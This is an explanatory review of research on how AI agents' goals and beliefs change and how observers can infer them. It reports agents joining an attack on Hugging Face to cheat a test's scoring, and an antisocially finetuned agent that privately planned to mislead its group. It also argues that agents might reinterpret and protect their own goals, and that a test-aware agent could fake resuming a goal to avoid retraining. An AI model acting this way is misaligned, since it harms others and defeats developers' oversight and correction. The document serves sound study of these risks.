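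Writing out a short chain of reasoning raised accuracy to 74.5 per cent in the cases where the answer should stay the same, and barely affected accuracy in the other cases. Telling models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of task. Further training on a task helped a great deal on that task but only modestly on others. One exception to the pattern was a task about tracking changing situations, where models that answered without written reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should change. All ten models were small by current standards.

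Park and colleagues studied answers rather than goals. If agents treat goals the same way, an agent with two good reasons for a project might abandon it when a user withdraws one of them. An observer who didn't know about the other reason would think the agent had responded sensibly.

### Persuasion with and without reasons

A manager who only repeats "leave it" gives the restaurant cook no reason to stop baking, but repetition works surprisingly well on language models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models try to change one another's answers. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers varied what the other model saw of this thinking:

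| What accompanies the persuader's message | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text units of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Showing persuaders' thinking made them more successful, but so did showing nonsense of the same length. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from length and repetition. Content still matters, because showing thinking that didn't match the message worked less well than showing none.

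Seeing a persuader's reasoning made models easier to persuade, but thinking before they responded made them harder to mislead. On factual questions that models had at first answered correctly, those that thought were less likely to accept a wrong answer, by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader's thinking was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. Models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion, where they had no known fact to rely on.

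These experiments measure what a model answers, which may not affect what it does next. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion on one subject changes an agent's work on another. An agent first gave its view on a controversial question, such as whether to pursue climate engineering research. It then read either an argument for the opposite view or a neutral text. Next, it had to restate the position and name something it would consider if the subject came up again. Afterwards it wrote code or researched an unrelated topic on the web, such as how to help a friend stop smoking.

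Persuasion lengthened web research by 56 per cent and increased the number of websites visited by 16.3 per cent, relative to a baseline. In coding, persuaded agents finished faster but made larger revisions. An argument about the climate is no reason to consult more websites about smoking, so the persuasion influenced the agents' behaviour without giving them a reason to change it. It seems to have changed how the agents pursued their goal rather than which goal they pursued, and visiting more websites may have improved some reports.

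If the new opinion caused the change in behaviour, the agents that were easiest to persuade should have changed their behaviour most. Jeong and colleagues found that susceptibility to persuasion did not reliably predict the change in behaviour. Something else about the persuasive conversation, such as its tone, may have been responsible. But their measure of susceptibility is noisy. In the baseline without a persuasive tactic, the main model, gpt-4.1-nano, still made a lasting change of opinion in 51.5 per cent of trials, compared with 63 to 69 per cent when the argument used a tactic such as citing authorities. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its opinion more often in the baseline than when a tactic was used. Because the models' opinions are this unstable, a changed answer is weak evidence that a model has been persuaded.

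Agents can also adopt goals from one another. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Levine notes that this goal came from another agent, not from a human. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on a shared message board quickly joined the attack. METR reports that they did so because they thought it would help the group cheat the test's scoring and were inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

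### How much do corrected beliefs explain?

In a classical model, an agent with a fixed goal changes its action because its beliefs have changed. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for this pattern in a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to move around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The agent could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move.

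The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points they also asked the model about its situation, such as whether it held the key. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move (2.1 per cent) coincided with any of six such answers becoming correct or incorrect.

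This shows that few of the model's changes of move came from correcting a mistake about where things were. Other beliefs may still have mattered. A chess player can know exactly where all the pieces are and still change their mind about a move several times while working out what each option would lead to. The six questions covered the current state of the grid, not which route was shortest, so they would miss most of what the model could learn by planning.

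Okcu and colleagues also compared moves with estimates of the agent's beliefs and values:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. The average gap between its moves and these estimates fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to the model's beliefs and values without giving it a clearer representation of the grid. But the estimated values predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves in positions held back for testing, so part of the gap may reflect errors in the estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, which is stronger evidence of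 a gap.

The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its probability of making the move it would otherwise have chosen was still below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The inserted sentence gave no argument, but it appeared in the model's own reasoning, where conclusions normally have some thought behind them. People also rely on their earlier conclusions without repeating the reasoning, and would be just as vulnerable if someone could alter their notes.

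More capable models may have a smaller gap. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others, such as whether to test a patient or accept a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number, the model's degree of belief.

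If a model acts on a consistent belief, its stated probabilities and its decisions should predict each other. In the most capable models they did, accounting for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Weaker models were much less consistent. This suggests that more capable models act on their beliefs consistently, at least in one-off decisions. But the prompts often supplied the costs and benefits, so the result shows that beliefs guide a model's choices when someone else sets the goal. It does not rule out that beliefs also change the model's goals.

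### Beliefs inserted by training

Researchers can also give a model a belief by *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training it further on invented articles, reports and forum posts that all treat some claim as true. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used this method to change what a model believed about people who use AI. They wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents. The sets described the same tasks, such as reviewing scientific literature, and differed only in the motive they attributed to users. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set.

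The trained copies of Qwen3-32B endorsed the claims in their documents, and the researchers found signs of the new beliefs in the models' internal activity. The models then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. When they had no information about the other player, antisocial models expected less back than prosocial models did, and they sent less to people.

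Expected returns can't explain everything, although someone with fixed values who expects less back does have a good reason to send less. After seeing a record of ten generous exchanges by an AI user, prosocial and antisocial models expected almost the same return on $10, about $15. A player who cared only about expected winnings would send the full $10 and gain about $5. Prosocial models sent about $8.60, but antisocial ones sent $3.70. When the researchers repeated the work with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, antisocial training produced slightly higher expected returns from an unfamiliar person ($13.20 against $12.60) but smaller transfers ($1.10 against $3.40).

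Antisocial models may have given less because they were more averse to the risk of getting nothing back, or because they put less weight on the other player's payoff. Prosocial models also gave more on average in a version where the other player could not return anything. This gives some support to the second explanation, though the results for antisocial models varied a lot between training runs.

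The clearest sign that agents' goals can change, and not only their predictions, comes from a simulation in which five agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. All 15 groups with one antisocial agent exhausted the resource within a year, while 14 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent sustained it. In every run with an antisocial agent, that agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. Believing that other people are exploitative gives an agent a reason to be cautious, but it isn't obviously a reason to exploit them first.

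The model may have drawn that conclusion from its new belief, or training on descriptions of exploitation may have made exploitation more likely in its output. When Kumar and colleagues regenerated the documents with few descriptions of how AI assistants behave, the new beliefs persisted. They also found that training on discussions of misaligned AI produced a different pattern of behaviour. These results make it less likely that the model was only imitating badly behaved assistants, but they don't show that it reasoned from the belief to the behaviour.

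Other evidence also suggests that this kind of training doesn't work mainly by giving the model reasons. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied what makes inserted facts stick, and tested documents that attributed the claim to different people and institutions. It found that consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more than whether the sources looked credible, which would matter to a reader who treated the documents as testimony.

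*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) separates the effects of a particular belief from those of a generally gloomy or cheerful outlook. In most of the sets of models tested, models trained to think themselves worthless voiced their own needs 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than models trained to think themselves worthy. Other pairs of negative and positive beliefs made a difference of only 3.9 to 7.9 points. One would expect this gap if the content of the belief mattered. But confidence and persistence on hard problems changed with any negative belief, and conformity did not change.

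Beliefs from a prompt are less durable than beliefs from training on documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt. The models believed these facts more firmly than an ordinary model would, but gave way under repeated challenge more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The source of a belief also matters when testing whether restoring an agent's old beliefs brings back its old behaviour. Deleting a sentence from a prompt restores the old text exactly, whereas training a model to give up an inserted belief changes its weights again and could alter its values too.

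### Agents that reason about their own goals

In all these experiments, someone other than the agent changed its text or training. A more capable agent might also change its goals by thinking about what they are. The argument that this will happen begins with how developers train agents to break a large task into subgoals, ask what each is for, and drop those that no longer serve the task. Because the user's request differs from these subgoals mainly in its label, an agent that is good at asking why it is pursuing a subgoal could ask the same question about the request.

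A language-model agent that asked what its goals are would not find a clear answer. Nobody wrote its deepest goals down, and they exist only as tendencies in its weights, which neither the agent nor its developers fully understand. The agent has a reason to investigate, because it is likely to fail at a goal it misunderstands. In doing so, it may consider situations far from anything in its training, such as how it should act on its values if it had much more power. Its training may support several answers there, and the one it settles on may not be the one its developers intended. If it can store conclusions in long-term memory, it has to reach such a conclusion only once for it to last. It might then protect its new understanding from further change, for the same reasons that lead other agents to preserve their final goals.

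One objection is that an agent may be able to reason about a goal without being able to drop it. People can wonder why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and developers have trained models very thoroughly to follow instructions. Defenders of the argument answer that hunger strikers stay hungry but refuse to eat because they have adopted a goal that overrides the drive. This example shows that explicit reasoning can override a drive in people, but not how often it would do so in a model. Hunger strikers also usually act on something they already cared about, such as justice.

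Another objection is that questioning a goal is a poor way to achieve it. An agent that goes to fetch coffee won't bring any if it decides on the way to do something else. This counts against replacing a goal but not against trying to understand it better, which is all the argument requires. The agent may never think it has changed its goal. Like the diamond-making machine that has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, it may believe it has worked out what the goal meant all along.

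Defenders of current methods can also point out that a well-trained model has good values to reason with, and that a kind ten-year-old seldom grows into a cruel adult, however much they reflect. But a child's kindness rests partly on emotions that persist as the child's opinions change, and it isn't clear that a model has anything equivalent. Developers could train agents not to question their main goals, or monitor their written reasoning for signs that they are doing so. Both would probably help for a time, but agents use the same skills to question a request as to interpret a vague one, so it is hard to train away the questioning without making them worse at interpreting requests.

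The experiments above are somewhat reassuring, because written reasoning mostly made models better at keeping to an assigned goal, retaining a justified answer and resisting a false one. But they don't test the argument directly, because the tasks lasted only tens of steps, the instructions were fairly clear, and nothing prompted the agents to ask why they should follow them. A direct test would let agents reason at length about their ultimate purpose, then give them tasks in which the intended understanding of that purpose and competing ones call for different actions. An agent could describe the intended purpose correctly while acting on another, so researchers would have to check its actions as well as its statements.

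## How can behaviour be predicted when goals may change?

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show what the agent wanted, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Economists call this an *identification problem*. It matters for prediction because two agents who have always made the same choices may choose differently once they learn something new.

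### Different minds behind the same choices

Tsakas (2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband has Guillain–Barré syndrome, which has left him completely paralysed. He may or may not recover within a year, and we want to know how likely she thinks it is. Suppose we offer her some bets, and she would rather have $100 if he recovers than $100 if he doesn't. She may think he will probably recover. But she may instead think the chances are even, and value money more if he recovers because they could enjoy it together. Here are the expected utilities of three offers under each explanation:

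| Offer | Even chances, money worth twice as much if he recovers | Recovery twice as likely as not, money worth the same either way |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if he recovers | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 |
| $50 whatever happens | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| $100 if he doesn't recover | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 |

We get the right-hand column from the middle one by doubling the weight of recovery, halving the utility of money if he recovers, and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Every number on the right is two thirds of the number beside it, so the ranking is the same, as it would be for any other bets we offered.

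Now suppose a doctor convinces her that the chance of recovery is exactly 1/3. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, she is now indifferent between the two $100 bets, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. If money is worth the same either way, she prefers the bet against recovery. To separate the two explanations, the observer has to know her credence after the news, not just which way it moved. For example, a test result that is twice as likely if he is going to recover would double the weight of recovery under both explanations, and the rankings would still agree.

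Savage's theory avoids the problem by requiring an outcome to be equally good in every state. According to Tsakas, choices between acts reveal beliefs only if we make this assumption independently of the choices. Baccelli (2019), however, in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only when the agent can influence which state comes about. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that choices often determine both beliefs and utilities if the agent departs from expected utility in certain ways.

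Even if only one pair of credences and utilities fits an agent's preferences, the agent may not have that pair. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, imagine Sherlock Holmes taking on Moriarty's credences and utilities while keeping his own preferences. Holmes would no longer be maximising expected utility, but the standard method of inferring credences and utilities from preferences would assign him the same numbers as before. Real people also depart from expected utility theory. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. An observer who assumed that they maximise expected utility would have to conclude that they value the same $10 differently in the two shops.

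### Watching an agent over time

A longer record doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a commuter takes the number 7 bus to work every morning. We could explain this by a reward of 10 for starting work. We could also explain it by a reward of 10 for boarding the number 7 at home and none for starting work, with a penalty of 10 for leaving work without starting. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for making such substitutes:

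new reward = old reward + β × expected h(next situation) − h(present situation)

Here β is how much the agent weights the next step relative to the present one, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. In the example, β is 1 for simplicity, and h is 10 at work and 0 elsewhere. The best action is the same under both rewards as long as the buses run as they do now. If the bus company swaps the routes of the number 7 and the number 9, a commuter rewarded for starting work changes to the number 9, while one rewarded for boarding the number 7 stays on it and ends up on the wrong side of town.

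Prediction can still work well while conditions stay the same. Rawat and Rust mention a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a set it had not been fitted to. They also describe what happened when conditions changed for a simulated four-legged robot. It had learned from demonstrations by a method that mixed up the reward with the way its body moved, and it failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained by a method that separated reward from movement learned to crawl.

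An observer who already knows an agent's values can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Researchers have estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players care only about winning the game. Levine describes an agent that is scored on curing a patient and must choose between two treatments, one of which suits a particular condition. An experimenter varies the chance that the patient has that condition, and infers how well the agent thinks each treatment works from the point at which it switches between them. Conversely, an observer who knows the agent's beliefs can infer its rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. But if an agent has just dropped a goal, and both its beliefs and its values may have changed, the observer can't assume that either is known in order to infer the other.

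### When the agent may also be irrational

These methods assume that agents choose well, or at least that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's biases and errors. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

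Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because the planner might ignore it. Take someone who applies to a university. All of these explanations fit:

- They want a place and choose sensible means.
- They want to avoid getting a place and reliably choose the worst means of avoiding it.
- They want nothing and follow a fixed rule that tells them to apply.
- They want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.

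Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. By this measure, the sensible explanation is not the simplest. Saying that someone wants to avoid a place and plans badly takes hardly any more code than saying that they want to reach it and plan well, because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. The fixed rule and the momentary wants are simpler, since they add almost nothing to the policy itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases, which are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

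The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that sensible explanations are more complex. The reversal of signs is harder to dismiss, and more observation wouldn't resolve it, because they already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Such an observer could predict everything the agent would do, including how it would respond to any piece of news. So the result limits what we can learn about an agent's reasons, but it doesn't directly limit what we can predict. Real observers need the reasons because they have seen only part of the policy and have to guess the rest.

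Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants. The assumption that nobody systematically chooses the worst means to their ends would be enough to exclude the perverse applicant.

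### What later work has added

An assumption about how people plan will never be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about their goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out the conditions under which the standard assumptions still lead to the correct reward function. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of planning led to large errors about what people wanted, and a better model reduced them.

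Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from false beliefs by making stronger assumptions. In their example, a person compares two short paths that a robot might take across a grid to find treasure. One path goes a single step to the left edge, and the other takes two steps. The person prefers the shorter path because they wrongly think that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. An observer who knew that the robot would not reappear, and assumed that the person knew this too, would conclude that the person valued reaching the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead give each path a score:

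score = rewards along the path + value the person expects to follow from its end point

The method estimates the person's goal and the expected value separately from many comparisons, so the mistaken belief affects only the expected value. This provably works if a reward function can express the person's long-run preferences and the person makes every choice with the same beliefs about how the future will unfold. Someone who discovered halfway through that the robot doesn't reappear would not meet the second condition, so the method would have to treat their choices before and after the discovery separately.

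Agents that are still learning reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents about which we know only that, over time, they do almost as well as if they had followed the best policy from the start. Their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. An observer therefore could not predict what such an agent would do if its favourite action became less rewarding. The paper obtains better guarantees by assuming that the agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

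### Inferring goals and beliefs together

*Bayesian theory of mind* uses the same kind of assumption to infer an agent's goals and beliefs at once. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, calculate the probability of each action by

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β × Q(b, a))

Q(b, a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g for an agent with belief b that starts with action a. The symbol ∝ means that we scale the results so that the probabilities of all available actions sum to 1. The number β (unrelated to the β above) sets how strongly the agent favours lower-cost actions. An observer applies Bayes's rule to every combination of goal and belief, and the combinations that would have made the agent's actions low-cost become more probable.

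Suppose that a player needs a key from one of two boxes. Going first to the box where the player thinks the key is has a utility of −6, and going first to the other one has a utility of −7. If β is 1, the player goes first to the box where they expect the key with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If an observer has no idea which box the player expects the key to be in, and then sees the player walk to box 2, the observer should raise their credence that the player expects the key there from 0.5 to about 0.73.

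Ying and colleagues tested how well this matches people's judgements. They made 20 animations of a player in a maze looking for keys, some hidden in boxes, to reach one of four gems. One group of people wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true at different points in the animations. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.40 when Ying and colleagues replaced the planning player in the model with one that just moved closer to the gem, and to 0.10 when the model assumed that the player always knew where the keys were.

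In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. People then became less confident that the player thought box 3 was empty, and the model's estimate of that probability also fell. This suggests that people explain actions by working out goals and beliefs together. The experiment doesn't show that their judgements are right, because it compared the model with those judgements and not with the beliefs of a real player. Ying and colleagues also chose some of the model's settings to maximise its correlation with the human judgements.

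A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the model gives each player one goal throughout, although the player's beliefs can change at every step. In the model, any change of direction must therefore come from new information or from chance. To detect a change of goal, we would have to add a probability that the goal changes between one step and the next. If we set this probability at zero, we would never detect a change, and if we set it high, we would infer one whenever a player turned round.

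### Three hypotheses about what an agent will do

Suppose Ines is training for a marathon, which she took up because she believed that running would protect her heart. We might explain her training in three ways. On the *fixed-goal* hypothesis, she wants to be healthy for its own sake and works out from this whether to run. On the *stored-value* hypothesis, running has become attractive through experience, and only further experience will change that. On the *revisable-goal* hypothesis, she has come to value running for its own sake, and what she learns could change this value too. The hypotheses lead to different predictions:

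| What happens | Fixed goals | Stored values | Revisable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about costs: training will take more hours | She recalculates at once, and stops if it is no longer worthwhile | She carries on until long sessions have worn her out several times | She recalculates at once |
| News about the goal's worth: the marathon will do her less good than she thought | She values it less at once | She values it as much as before, until she notices poorer results | She values it less as a means to health, but may value it as much for its own sake |
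| She stops believing that running helps her heart at all | She stops, unless running serves another of her goals | She carries on, but less and less if running no longer feels rewarding | She may carry on indefinitely, or decide that running isn't worth having for itself |
| Someone offers to change what she wants | She refuses to become indifferent to health, but would give up the wish to run if it were useless | She makes no special effort to protect her goals | She may accept if she sees good reasons for the change |

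News about the drawbacks of running can show whether Ines relies on stored values, but not whether her goals are fixed or revisable. A better test of that is whether she keeps running after she loses her original reason for it. If she does, though, she might have a new final goal, an outdated stored value, or just a plan she hasn't reconsidered. Observing her for longer helps, because a stored value should fade as disappointing runs accumulate. The prediction that she will protect her concern for health assumes that she judges the future by her present goals, which not every rational agent must do.

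The revisable-goal hypothesis is the hardest to refute, because it allows her either to carry on or to stop in several of these cases. To make it as testable as the others, its defenders would have to say in advance which experiences or arguments would change which goals.

An agent may also fit different hypotheses at different times. In the devaluation experiments, rats' sensitivity to a spoiled reward depended on how much they had practised. When their instructions changed, some language models switched, while others kept pursuing profit, which resembles a stored value. It therefore makes sense to divide probability among the hypotheses and adjust it as evidence comes in.

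### Restoring the old belief

Suppose a university applicant decides not to apply after all. An observer thinks it equally likely that the applicant came to believe the best teachers had left and that the applicant came to care less about scholarship. The observer then convinces the applicant that the best teachers are there. Suppose the applicant now applies with a probability of 0.9 if a changed belief was the cause, and 0.2 if changed values were. If the applicant does apply, the observer's credence that a belief was the cause becomes

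(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the applicant still doesn't apply, it becomes 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

The probabilities are not 1 and 0 because other things affect what people do. An applicant whose belief has returned may have accepted a job in the meantime, or may have deleted the goal, as the shopping agent written in GOAL did. An applicant who cares less about scholarship may apply because the conversation felt like pressure. If this were common enough to raise the probability that such an applicant applies from 0.2 to 0.6, a renewed application would raise the observer's credence only to 0.6.

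The observer can make a prediction without deciding between the causes. Before the test, the probability that the applicant would apply was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the applicant applies and the same situation comes up next year, the probability of applying again is about 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77. Repeating the test would add less evidence than the formula implies, because an applicant who gave in to pressure once may well do so again.

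For language-model agents, researchers could estimate figures like the 0.9 and 0.2 by running many copies, changing a belief in some and an assigned goal in others, and counting how many in each group resume the goal. For people, an observer usually has to estimate them from how others behaved in similar situations, and those people's reasons are also uncertain.

### Hidden beliefs, strategic conduct and untested situations

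The test requires the observer to know which belief to restore. If the applicant stayed away because of a rumour about fees, news about the teachers would make no difference, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the applicant's values had changed. The observer could ask the agent and, if it is an AI, also read its written reasoning. Levine notes that the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on such transcripts, but that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

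An agent may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Suppose an agent's values have changed, but it knows that its developers will retrain it if it doesn't resume its old goal. It might then resume the goal with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The observer's credence in a changed belief would rise only to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, so the observer would learn almost nothing from the test. An observer who didn't account for the threat of retraining would still calculate 0.82. Tests are more informative if the agent doesn't know about them or gains nothing by passing, but both conditions are difficult to arrange with a capable agent.

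Even an honest agent with known, fixed values can be unpredictable in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. They construct two models of the disease that make the same predictions for the usual patients. In one, treatment A works for 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B for 80 per cent. In the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

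Sometimes an observer can rule out some actions. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, assuming that the agent is competent and chooses what it believes is best. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common among the cases the observer has seen. If most of the usual patients had already had that blood pressure, the two models could not have differed so much on them. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every explanation that fits the observations. An observer who can't tell why an agent dropped a goal can still rely on those predictions, and can next test the agent in a case where the explanations lead to different predictions.
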